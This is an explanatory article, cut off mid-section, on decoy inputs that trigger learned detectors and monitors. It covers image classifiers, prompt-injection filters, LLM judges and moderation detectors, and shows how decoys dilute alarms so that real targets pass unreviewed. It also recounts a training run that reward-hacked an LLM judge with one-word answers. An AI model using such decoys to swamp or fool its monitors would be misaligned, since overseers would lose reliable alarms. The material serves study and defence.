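# Decoy inputs that trigger learned detectors and monitors

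## Detectors, false alarms and decoys

A learned detector is a program that gives each input a score and fires when the score passes a threshold. A training procedure fits its rule to examples that people have already sorted into the thing they want to find and everything else. Spam filters, camera systems that scan schools for guns, and filters that screen requests to chatbots all work this way. A decoy is an input that a person or an automatic search made or picked to make such a detector fire even though the thing its builders wanted to find is absent.

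Suppose a company wants to detect phishing emails. It gathers thousands of emails, has staff label each one, and trains a model that outputs a score between 0 and 1. It is safer to read this score as a measure of resemblance than as the probability people often take it for. The score is high for emails that resemble the phishing examples in whatever ways the model learned to detect during training. The company separately chooses a threshold above which it blocks an email. Lowering the threshold catches more phishing but also blocks more legitimate mail.

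A monitor is a detector that watches a running system and raises an alarm or blocks an action when it fires. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a monitor that guards a deployed language model against jailbreaks, prompts written to get forbidden help from the model. The first stage screens with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

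### Counting errors

A detector's true target is what it is meant to find, as judged by a trusted reference such as a careful human. Firing on a true target is a hit, and not firing is a miss. On anything else, firing is a false alarm and not firing is correct.

The word "careful" matters in that definition because a hurried person is a poor reference. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and found that small alterations computed to mislead image classifiers also swayed the viewers. As their own reference, the researchers used the label a human had given the unaltered picture, assuming that a small alteration does not turn a cat into a dog.

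At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of true targets on which it fires, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-targets on which it fires. The AUROC does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random target above a random non-target, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones no operator would choose, a high value is a poor guide to how many false alarms the detector will raise in a day.

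A detector's false positive rate (FPR) depends on what counts as firing. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material a language model will read. The filter could deny an input outright or refer it to a human reviewer. One run had an FPR of 11.70% and a detection rate of 94.77% if referrals count as firing, but an FPR of 1.51% and a detection rate of 0.80% if only denials count.

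A detector's FPR also depends on the kind of input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, another prompt-injection detector, fired on 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. It fired on far more of the harmless outputs from software tools that AI agents use: 30.1% in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. The outputs it flagged contained no instructions; a typical one was a password confirmation. Tool outputs were plausibly out-of-distribution (OOD) for this detector, meaning unlike the inputs its developers trained and tested it on. Across all the detectors in the study, false alarms on ordinary text did not predict false alarms on tool outputs.

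Many such errors come from surface features, which are properties that accompany the true target in the training data but do not make anything a true target. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector called WARD-2B on web pages whose pop-ups carried malicious instructions. The attacks had compromised the agents in about nine runs out of ten, but after the retraining they stopped working altogether. When the malicious instructions were replaced with legitimate notices, the original detector fired on 1.1% of the harmless pages, while the retrained one fired on 38.9% with one type of web agent and 76.7% with another. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups as attacks. *False Sense of Security* (2026) found that probes that screen for malicious requests had similarly learned to detect trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions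 rather than harmfulness.

### What makes an input a decoy

Most false alarms are accidents. In October 2025 armed police in Baltimore County handcuffed a 16-year-old after an AI gun detector flagged his empty crisp packet, according to BBC News' *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*. The school's safety team had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal missed the cancellation and passed the matter on. The packet triggered the detector, but it was not a decoy because nobody had arranged it to look like a gun.

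Accidental false alarms follow a pattern. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) points out that in computer security they mostly come from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups that read large amounts of data or engineers using emergency access during an outage. Anyone who knows the pattern can reproduce it on purpose. A decoy differs from an accidental false alarm in how the input came to be there, so a backup job timed and shaped to set off the monitor would be a decoy even if it were identical to one that set it off by accident last week. As a result, an operator can measure the rate of accidental false alarms in advance, but the number of decoys is up to whoever makes them.

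A decoy can arise without anyone designing it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found their decoys when a training run went wrong. They were training a language model with an LLM judge, a second language model that compared each answer with a reference solution and gave a reward if the two agreed. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many consisted only of an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept accepting them. The training procedure had tried many outputs and reinforced the ones that earned rewards, and this selection is enough to meet the definition of a decoy.

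Evasion is the opposite of a decoy attack. A true target goes undetected, as when a phishing email reaches the inbox or a jailbreak gets an answer. Most research on attacks against detectors has concerned evasion. The common term "adversarial example" covers both kinds of attack, because the definition that Elsayed and colleagues adopt requires only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake. Under that definition, the alteration need not be invisible, though people often assume it must be.

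Decoys differ in how they look to a person. Some resemble nothing recognizable, such as the patterns of static and stripes that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which a classifier labelled as handwritten digits with 99.99% confidence. Others are legible and harmless, and share the target's surface features without containing the target. The bare word "Solution" is one example, because so many real solutions begin with it, and a legitimate pop-up shown to the retrained WARD detector would be another. A third kind is an ordinary input with a perturbation too slight to alter what the input is. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless images imperceptibly so that guard models, separate models that label requests or outputs as safe or unsafe, classed them as unsafe.

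These categories are based on appearance, and their underlying mechanisms overlap. Some of the unrecognisable images that Nguyen and colleagues made did contain a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on a white ground for "baseball". The perturbations of Shi and colleagues push an image's internal representation in the guard model towards that of genuinely unsafe images, so the model arguably detects a surface feature that people can't see. Appearance still matters to the people who review the alarms. A reviewer can see at once that static is not a digit and that someone is probably trying to fool the detector. A perturbed holiday photograph looks ordinary, so the reviewer would naturally conclude that the detector is broken.

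### What a decoy maker gains

When a detector's output determines a reward, a decoy can earn an undeserved reward. The model that answered "Solution" received the same reward as a model that had solved the problem, and a student facing an automatic essay grader would have the same incentive to use a decoy.

If a detector blocks the inputs it flags, a decoy denies service to whoever sent it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) considers an attacker who inserts a short string into the template that a victim's software adds to every request, so that the safety filter rejects the victim's harmless questions. In Shi and colleagues' scenario, the attacker, perhaps a competing service, posts altered pictures on public sites and waits for strangers to upload them. In both cases, the filter does more damage the more strictly the operator enforces its decisions.

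Defenders can use the same trick. The security company Tracebit hid short texts on forbidden topics inside fake secrets in a cloud account, where an AI agent breaking into the account would find them. Reading the text triggered the safety guardrails of the agent's model or the model's provider, and the agent stopped. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports that, across 152 runs with five leading models, the share of runs that reached full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. Schneier's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) notes that this works only on agents that have guardrails. It is debatable whether these texts are decoys in the strict sense. Their topics really are forbidden, but nobody in the exchange wants help with them, and the guardrails stop a real attack for an unrelated reason.

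The remaining aim is to make alarms so frequent that people stop heeding them. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) presents an attack with this aim. It assumes a website where a classifier sorts posts, for instance into hate speech and the rest, and a separate detector flags posts that someone seems to have altered to fool the classifier. A human moderator reviews the flagged posts. The attack adds words to a post so that the detector fires while the classifier still gives the right answer and the meaning stays the same. The moderator checks each alarm, finds the classifier correct, and after enough repetitions distrusts the detector. In tests with three detectors on four sets of texts, detection accuracy fell by between 20 and 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the texts. Somebody did tamper with these posts, so the alarms are false only if "attack" means an attempt to fool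 the classifier, which is how Rusert uses the word and probably how a busy moderator would see it.

### How decoys dilute the alarms

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of which are true targets. It catches 90% of the targets and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 8% of its alarms are real. Now someone adds 10,000 decoys, 1% as many as the original inputs, each with an 80% chance of triggering the monitor. The decoys cause about 8,000 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real falls to about 1%.

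| | Without decoys | With 10,000 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| True targets caught | 90 | 90 |
| True targets missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms from ordinary inputs | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| False alarms from decoys | 0 | about 8,000 |
| All alarms | about 1,090 | about 9,090 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 1% |

In general, with T true targets, a detection rate d, N ordinary non-targets, an FPR of f, and D decoys that each succeed with probability s:

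share of alarms that are real = T·d / (T·d + N·f + D·s)

The number of false alarms from decoys does not depend on the FPR measured on ordinary inputs, f. Reducing f to zero would remove every accidental false alarm, but with the decoys coming in, only 90 of 8,090 alarms would be real, which is still about 1%. With about 1,360 decoys (less than 0.14% of the traffic) instead of 10,000, the attacker could halve the original 8% share of real alarms.

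The arithmetic for accidental false alarms is old. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a monitor that caught every intrusive record would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson wrote that "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". He stated that the traffic figures were assumptions, and the point at which a security officer gives up was his own belief, not a measurement. That belief did fit some existing lore, since security people had long known that the time to get past an ordinary burglar alarm is during the working day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

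Decoys can do harm even if reviewers still trust the monitor. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example stay diligent but have time for only 1,090 alarms, the number they received before the decoys. They used to see all 90 true targets that the monitor caught. If they now pick at random from 9,090 alarms, they will see about 11. The other 79 will trigger alarms but get through because nobody reviews them. Enough decoys can therefore achieve much of what evasion does without disguising any true targets.

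## Why learned detectors respond to inputs that are not their target

In the worked example with 10,000 decoys, each decoy had an assumed 80% chance of triggering the monitor. Whether a decoy maker can reach a rate like that depends on what the detector learned. A training procedure runs the detector on labelled examples, measures how far its scores fall from the labels, and adjusts it to shrink the gap. The procedure doesn't require a description of the target. If the phishing emails in the training set have more exclamation marks than the legitimate ones, counting exclamation marks shrinks the gap, and the trained detector will probably count them. Any feature (a measurable property of the input) that separates the classes in the training data can shrink the gap in the same way.

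### A detector built from 100 weak clues

Suppose a phishing detector reads 100 features of each email, such as the number of links and the share of words in capitals. Each feature is rescaled so that its mean is +0.2 for phishing emails and −0.2 for legitimate ones. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes overlap so much on each feature that a detector using only one would be wrong 42% of the time.

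The detector adds up all 100 features and fires when the sum is above 0. The sum averages 20 for phishing emails and −20 for legitimate ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in both classes. The threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so the detector misclassifies 2.3% of emails. If the two classes are equally common, no other rule would do better on emails like these.

The detector's confidence also follows from the sum. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that an email is phishing divided by the probability that it is legitimate. For an email with features x₁ to x₁₀₀, they come to:

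log-odds = Σ [(xᵢ + 0.2)² − (xᵢ − 0.2)²] / 2 = 0.4 × (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)

The average phishing email, with a sum of 20, has log-odds of 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1.

An email with five features at 10 and the other 95 at 0 has a sum of 50, which is three standard deviations above the average phishing email. Its log-odds are 20, or odds of about 485 million to 1. In practice, this might be a page of links and exclamation marks with no request to the reader. A careful person would call it junk rather than phishing, so it is a decoy, yet it scores far higher than most real phishing emails.

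The careful person's verdict doesn't follow from the arithmetic, which shows only that the decoy resembles neither class. A feature value of 10 is almost ten standard deviations from the phishing average, and a training set would practically never contain one. The log-odds only compare how well the two classes account for an input, so they can be very large even when both account for it very poorly. This is one reason detectors can be so confident far from their training data.

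In the example, the detector also gains little from using every feature that distinguishes the target. Ignoring ten of the 100 features would raise its error rate only from 2.3% to 2.9%. If one feature separated the training classes perfectly, the other 99 would add nothing to the detector's training accuracy.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested that last case by planting such a feature. They added one pixel to every training image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position identified the digit. A ResNet, a common type of image classifier, made no errors on the training images. On test images without the pixel, it was wrong 73.8% of the time, although the digits were just as legible.

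In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture during training. When the researchers then paired digits and textures at random, the ResNet's error rate rose from zero to 87.8%. With ten textures, a network that used only texture would be wrong about 90% of the time, so this one was almost ignoring the digits. A 3 on the sevens' background would be a decoy for a detector of sevens that had learned this way.

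### Too little sensitivity and too much

Jacobsen and colleagues give a general account of such failures. Their starting point is the pre-image of an input x, which is the set of all inputs that produce the same result as x. They define it at three levels, depending on what has to be the same:

- the layer pre-image contains every input that produces the same activations at a given layer of the network;
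- the logit pre-image contains every input that produces the same logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities;
- the argmax pre-image contains every input that gets the same final label.

Each set lies inside the next, because identical activations lead to identical scores and identical scores lead to the same label. Any useful classifier has large pre-images. For example, a cat detector should give much the same answer wherever the cat is in the picture. A pre-image becomes a problem when it includes inputs that a trusted reference would distinguish.

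An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* that differs from x but gives the same output from G, the part of the network in question, even though an oracle o (the trusted reference) labels the two inputs differently. That is, G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x). The network is too invariant because it doesn't respond to a change that alters the oracle's label.

The more familiar failure is a perturbation-based adversarial example. An algorithm alters an input x into x* so that the network's label changes to a wrong one, typically while the oracle's label stays the same. The network is too sensitive because it responds to a change that doesn't matter. Most research limits the size of the alteration, but the definition Jacobsen and colleagues use sets no limit.

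The phishing detector has both faults. It gives all emails with the same sum the same score, so one could gradually change an average phishing email, with every feature at 0.2, into an email with one feature at 20 and the rest at 0. The score would stay at 20 throughout, while everything that made the email look like phishing disappeared. One could also add 0.5 to every feature of an average legitimate email. Each change is half a standard deviation, too small to notice on its own, but together they raise the sum from −20 to 30.

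| | Sum of features | Log-odds of phishing | Largest single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical legitimate email | −20 | −8 | about 2.3 |
| Typical phishing email | 20 | 8 | about 2.7 |
| Legitimate email with 0.5 added to every feature | 30 | 12 | about 2.8 |
| Email with five features at 10 and the rest at 0 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

Both routes can lead to the same input. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the routes differ in their reference point. A misclassified input is a perturbed version of something in its own class and also an invariant version of something in the class the network gives it. A decoy maker can therefore start with a true target and remove whatever makes it a target while holding the score steady, or start with something harmless and push its score over the threshold, as Shi and colleagues did with imperceptibly altered photographs. Someone can also evade the detector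 by turning a harmless input into a true target without raising its score.

Good test results don't rule out excess invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with the task of telling which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point is on. They designed a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre but leaves out one coordinate. With many dimensions, one coordinate contributes so little to the distance that the classifier scored perfectly on the test points. But changing only that coordinate can move every point on the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output, and its accuracy then falls to chance.

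### Metameric sampling

In a typical network, it is hard to find the other inputs that produce the same output as a given image, because the layers discard information and can't be run in reverse. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a network that discards nothing. Its output contains as many numbers as its input, and every output corresponds to exactly one input. A few of the output numbers are the logits, one for each class, and only these determine the label. The researchers call the rest nuisance variables.

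This design allows a procedure they call metameric sampling:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its nuisance variables.
3. Join A's logits to B's nuisance variables.
4. Run the network backwards on the combination to get a new image.

The new image has exactly the same logits as A, so the network gives it the same label with the same probabilities. If the logits captured what makes A a picture of its class, the new image should show something of that class.

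On MNIST, the researchers could make an image that had the appearance of one digit but the logits of another. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they produced sets of pictures that showed different things but got identical probabilities from the network across all 1,000 classes. Some had coloured artefacts, but most looked close to natural photographs. With such a network, making a decoy takes one backward pass and no search.

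The network was accurate by the usual measures. It misclassified 0.39% of MNIST test digits, and its top prediction was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 30.4% for the standard network ResNet18 and 24.7% for the standard network ResNet50. Its nuisance variables also retained enough information to identify the digits. A separate classifier trained only on those variables had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than that of the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which does not reward a network for using more evidence once its labels are right. When they added a penalty for leaving class information in the nuisance variables, swapping those variables changed the style of an MNIST digit but no longer its identity.

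To check whether the effect was specific to invertible networks, the researchers also attacked ResNet152, a conventional ImageNet classifier that can't be run backwards. They adjusted one image over thousands of small steps until its 1,000 logits approximately matched those of another. As before, the adjusted images kept their own content, but the classifier scored them as something else.

The evidence for this is mainly pictures. Jacobsen and colleagues write that the method works on almost any image, but they give no success rate and did not ask a panel of people to label the results. Combining the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another can also produce combinations that never occur in real photographs. This hardly matters for decoys, since the person making them doesn't need them to be common, but it would weaken an estimate of ordinary error rates.

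### Asking people what they see

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested model metamers on people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to an observer, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that differs from a natural image or sound but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a neural network. Two of the researchers, Feather and McDermott, had introduced model metamers with other colleagues in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019).

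To make one, the researchers recorded a network's activations for a natural image at a chosen stage. They then started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that most reduces an error, until its activations at that stage matched the image's. Later stages receive only what earlier stages pass on, so activations that match at one stage also match at all later ones, and the final decision is the same. Activations at earlier stages can still differ, and generally did.

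Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original image and its activations matched the original's far better than the activations of randomly chosen pairs of images matched each other. Unlike Jacobsen and colleagues, they did not steer the image towards any other class, so its appearance depended on the network and the initial noise.

People recruited online then saw natural images and metamers for 300 milliseconds each and sorted them into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They classified natural images at least as accurately as participants in an earlier laboratory version, who scored 89%. Metamers from the early stages mostly resembled the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with each later stage and was close to the guessing rate by the last stages, while the networks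 still classified the metamers about as well as natural images. This happened with all ten networks in the main tests, five of which had been trained on larger collections of images.

At the late stages, most metamers looked like noise. The participants' errors there followed no detectable pattern, which rules out the possibility that they consistently mistook one thing for another, such as cats for dogs. Late-stage metamers from two speech-recognition networks also sounded like noise. People had to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip by choosing from a list of 793 words, and they could no longer do so with these metamers.

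Metamers differ from the static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2014, which only had to get a particular label from the network. A late-stage metamer of a bear also reproduces the activations that a real bear photograph causes at the chosen stage. An activation probe reading that stage or a later one would therefore receive almost the same numbers for both images, and adjusting its threshold could not separate them. A probe at an earlier stage might still be able to distinguish them.

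The stage at which networks and people diverge depends on what researchers match. *MAME* (2025), which adjusts images using live feedback from viewers, matched summaries of texture rather than complete sets of activations. It found that summaries from a network's lower layers were less well aligned with human perception than those from its higher layers.

Rewarding a network for separating labelled classes can't be the whole cause of these responses. Feather and colleagues also tested four networks that had learned without labels, by giving similar representations to different views of the same image, such as two crops of one photograph. Their late-stage metamers were about as unrecognisable as those of the networks trained with labels. It may be enough that a network can solve either kind of training task without representing everything people use to recognise objects. The researchers suggested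 that generative models, which estimate how likely an input is given its class, might do better, but nobody yet knew how to build ones that recognise objects at a human level.

### How far adversarial training helps

Adversarial training is a common defence against small perturbations. An algorithm alters each training example to mislead the network, and the network learns to give the altered example its original label. This addresses excess sensitivity, but Feather and colleagues did not know in advance whether it would also reduce excess invariance.

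Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks in this experiment were significantly more recognisable to people than those from ordinary networks. Training with random alterations of the same size had no such benefit. For every network the researchers tested, including these five, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images. The 16-option test also overstates how recognisable the metamers were, because a person can often pick the right category from a badly distorted picture.

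The improvement also didn't track how well a network resisted perturbations. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between resistance and how recognisable the metamers were was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. One modified version of AlexNet, an older network, had filters modelled on the visual cortex, and another had changes that reduce the distortion caused by shrinking an image. The version with the cortical filters was more resistant to fooling images (noise altered slightly to get a chosen label), but people recognised its metamers less often. An operator who knows that a detector withstands one sort of decoy therefore can't infer much about how it handles others.

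Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, examined what adversarially trained networks might share with human vision. They made images that matched originals in a network's second-to-last layer, then asked twelve people to tell the two apart using peripheral vision. This was nearly always easy when the images were made with an ordinary network. When they were made with an adversarially trained one, performance dropped almost to guessing as the images moved further from the centre of vision. These images still look quite different from the originals when viewed directly, so the resemblance is to a coarse part of human vision that summarises texture. It would not help a reviewer who looks straight at the input that triggered an alarm.

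### Several networks at once

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet50. Across the vision and hearing networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network.

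*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make one image match an original in several networks at once. The procedure cycles through the networks, adjusting the image for a few steps on each. If the networks have different blind spots, an image that matches the original in all of them should have less room to differ from it.

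Convolutional networks build up an image from small local patches. At a late stage, about 80% of the way through, single convolutional networks produced unrecognisable metamers, but groups of three or four produced recognisable ones, both with and without adversarial training. Grouping worked less well for transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. Groups of ordinary transformers produced images that looked unnatural and were unrecognisable. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that still scored low on recognition, which would make such decoys harder to spot by eye.

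No people took part, so "recognisable" here means that classifiers gave the metamer and the original the same label. Lukas and colleagues justify this by the close agreement between people and networks in the 2023 study. That study tested metamers made from one network at a time, and it is less certain that the agreement holds for metamers made from a whole group at once.

The same method also works on data that people don't look at, such as graphs. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. They started from random node features or random links and adjusted them until the network's activations matched those of a real graph. Several classic designs were extremely invariant, and changing the designs and the training only partly reduced this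 invariance.

Xu and colleagues also count the directions in which a decoy maker can change an input freely. If a network takes d numbers as input and its output near a given input responds to r independent directions of change, the other d − r directions are free, meaning that small changes along them have almost no effect on the output. The phishing detector takes 100 numbers and computes a single sum, so d is 100, r is 1 and there are 99 free directions. Most networks also set negative values to zero somewhere, which adds free directions wherever it happens. The count doesn't show whether a free direction leads out of the target class, and a good detector needs many free directions.

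For that reason they also compare the similarity of the two graphs (a) with how often the network gives their nodes the same label (b). Both values are between 0 and 1, and the consistency score is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A network that gives every node the same label in two graphs with a similarity of only 0.1 scores 0.1. The similarity is a mathematical substitute for human judgement, since people can't recognise a table of node features by looking at it. A low score is a reason to suspect false alarms, but someone would still have to check what the altered nodes represent.

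### The objection that the features are real

Some researchers would not call any of this a fault. They think networks use features that do predict the class, but that people don't perceive or don't rely on. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the best-known defence of this view, and Harrington and Deza build on their work. If this view is right, an image that looks like noise to a person may contain good evidence of "bear", judging by the training data.

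The idea explains why the networks are so accurate on new photographs, which would be surprising if they relied on quirks of the training set. It also suggests that adversarial training makes metamers easier for people to recognize because the alterations keep disrupting the fragile features that people don't use, so the network has to rely on more robust ones. The phishing detector fits the idea exactly, since all 100 of its features are real evidence and it weighs them as well as possible.

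The detector's owner still has a false alarm, because the goal was to find emails that try to steal passwords, and for that purpose all 100 features are surface features. They were good evidence because they usually occur with phishing, but a decoy maker puts them in an email that isn't phishing. Burnt toast causes the same problem for a smoke alarm, whose sensor correctly detects smoke particles even though the house isn't on fire.

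The objection does have force when deciding who or what the reference should be. Suppose a detector looks for tumours in scans and a biopsy settles each case. If the detector fires on a texture that no radiologist can see, and the biopsy finds a tumour, the alarm is a hit. Being unrecognisable to people makes an input a decoy only if people are the proper judges of the target, as they are when the task is to find pictures of bears. One way to distinguish a decoy from a hit is to add the feature to something known not to be a target and check whether the reference verdict changes. If the texture were edited into a healthy patient's scan, a biopsy would still find no tumour.

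Metamers transfer poorly between networks, which also counts against the strongest form of the objection. If networks had discovered the same real features that people miss, one network's metamers should usually work on another. Networks may still use different sets of real features, with each set being enough for the training task. The features would then be real, but this would give the owner of a particular detector no reason to trust the set it uses.

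People may have metamers too. Feather and colleagues concede that they can't check, because making metamers requires access to a system's internal responses, which nobody has for a human brain. Their main reply is that changes to training and design considerably reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so recognition doesn't seem to require them. Unlike the phishing detector, which has only its 100 numbers, a person who is unsure about an email can also ring the bank it claims to come from.

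## Decoys for image classifiers and physical sensors

Most decoy makers only have to raise the score for the chosen class, so they don't need a metamer. Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2014 how easy this is, and much of the later research on decoys builds on their "fooling images".

### Evolving images towards a high score

The researchers attacked two networks. LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, had an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, gave the wrong top label 42.6% of the time, respectable then but poor by later standards.

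They used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves images through random changes and selection:

1. Store the best-scoring image found so far for each class.
2. Pick a stored image at random and alter it at random.
3. Run the altered image through the network. If it beats the stored image for any class, put it in that image's place.

This procedure needs the network's scores but not its weights. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with two encodings, or ways of storing an image. The direct encoding stores separate numbers for every pixel and starts from random noise, so the results look like static. The indirect encoding stores a small pattern-generating network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. One change to this generator affects many pixels, which produces stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to a website had already used such generators to breed pictures that both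 people and AlexNet could recognise, and the researchers had hoped to get recognisable pictures too.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence in the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet resisted static fairly well, although the algorithm still found static images that scored at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Patterns fooled it more easily, with a median confidence of 88.11%, about the same as the 86.7% it gave to real photographs it classified correctly.

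The researchers also tried gradient ascent, which uses the classifier's weights to raise the score in small steps. This too produced mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. In all these experiments, the researchers themselves judged that people would not recognise the images.

Many of the patterns repeated a single element. When the researchers erased some copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the copies had been adding to the score. A network that had learned how an object's parts fit together should have given such images lower scores, since real photographs rarely contain many pairs of fox ears. AlexNet seems to have behaved more like the phishing detector that adds up 100 weak clues.

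Dog and cat classes resisted decoys best, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs and cats, so the network may have learned them more thoroughly. It also has many separate classes for similar breeds, and because the confidences must add up to 100%, an image that resembles one kind of spaniel gets a lower score for that breed when the others score too. If the second explanation is the main one, a detector with a single target would lack this protection, because it has no similar classes to share the score.

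Some decoys also worked on networks the algorithm had never used. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both gave it with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave the same top label to about 20%. Averaging the confidence of three networks did not stop the attack. The algorithm still found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 classes.

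### Retraining on the decoys

An obvious remedy is to label the decoys as a separate class and retrain the network on them. Nguyen and colleagues did this for each network, then attacked the retrained version with new fooling images.

On MNIST they repeated this until they had 15 networks, adding new decoys each time. The networks remained as accurate as before on real digits, but the algorithm kept finding decoys. The median confidence in these decoys was 97.42% for the second network, fell to 72.52% for the fourth, and was back up to 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though decoys made up about a quarter of the training images by then.

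On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers had put about seven times as many images in the decoy class as in an ordinary class, and the retraining did not work without this imbalance. They suspect a network can distinguish generated patterns from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits, which are only a few strokes on a plain background.

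The retrained AlexNet had apparently learned the style of the pattern generator, a surface feature of the decoys. When the researchers gave it 70 of the recognisable pictures from the breeding website, it put 45 of them in the decoy class. The new attack used the same kind of generator, so the drop to 11.7% is weak evidence that the network would resist decoys made in another way.

A simpler example helps explain the failure on MNIST. In *Fitted Learning*, Kardan and Stanley (2016) imagine a classifier that learns to separate apples from watermelons by weight. It would call a 50 kg fruit a watermelon because it has learned only a boundary between the two. A few very heavy examples labelled "neither" would fix this, since weight is the only measurement. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are far more ways to move away from the real digits, and each batch of decoys probably covers only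 some of them.

### Training a network to make decoys

Kardan and Stanley replaced the evolutionary algorithm with a second network, the fooling generator network. Its input is a set of random numbers, z, which stays fixed. Its output is an image, g(z), which goes into the classifier f. The classifier's weights also stay fixed, and training adjusts only the generator's weights to

minimise loss(f(g(z)), chosen label)

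The loss measures how far the classifier's output is from full confidence in the chosen label. When the loss is small enough, the generator's output is a decoy. The generator can be designed to keep pixel values within the legal range, so the search needs no separate rule. Unlike the evolutionary algorithm, the method requires complete access to the classifier.

The researchers made 20 attempts for each digit on an ordinary MNIST classifier and counted an attempt as a success if the image got more than 99% confidence within 10,000 updates. All 200 succeeded, in fewer than 13 updates on average. A generator was often unnecessary, since the classifier confidently labelled more than 60% of random noise images as an 8.

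They then tested a classifier with a competitive overcomplete output layer (COOL). This layer gives each class several output units, which compete for a fixed total during training, and multiplies their outputs to get the class's score. With two units per class, each learns to output 0.5 when the class is present, and the scaled score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If an unfamiliar image produces outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is the same but the score is only 0.36. Competition pushes the units to respond differently, so they tend to agree only on inputs close to the training examples.

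COOL reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 47%, and the average attempt took more than 5,000 updates. No attempt succeeded for the digit 1. The COOL classifier was about as accurate on real digits as the ordinary one (99.18% and 99.14%). COOL worked better than retraining did on MNIST, but an attacker with full access could still expect a decoy after two or three tries for most digits.

### Fooling a face detector through a camera

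These decoys were files fed directly into a network. A decoy for a security camera must still work after it is shown on a screen or printed on paper and then captured through a lens and sensor, and the attacker may learn only whether the detector fired. McCoyd and Wagner (2016) worked under these conditions in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*. They wanted a picture that a guard would not notice as a face but that would make an automated system count an extra person.

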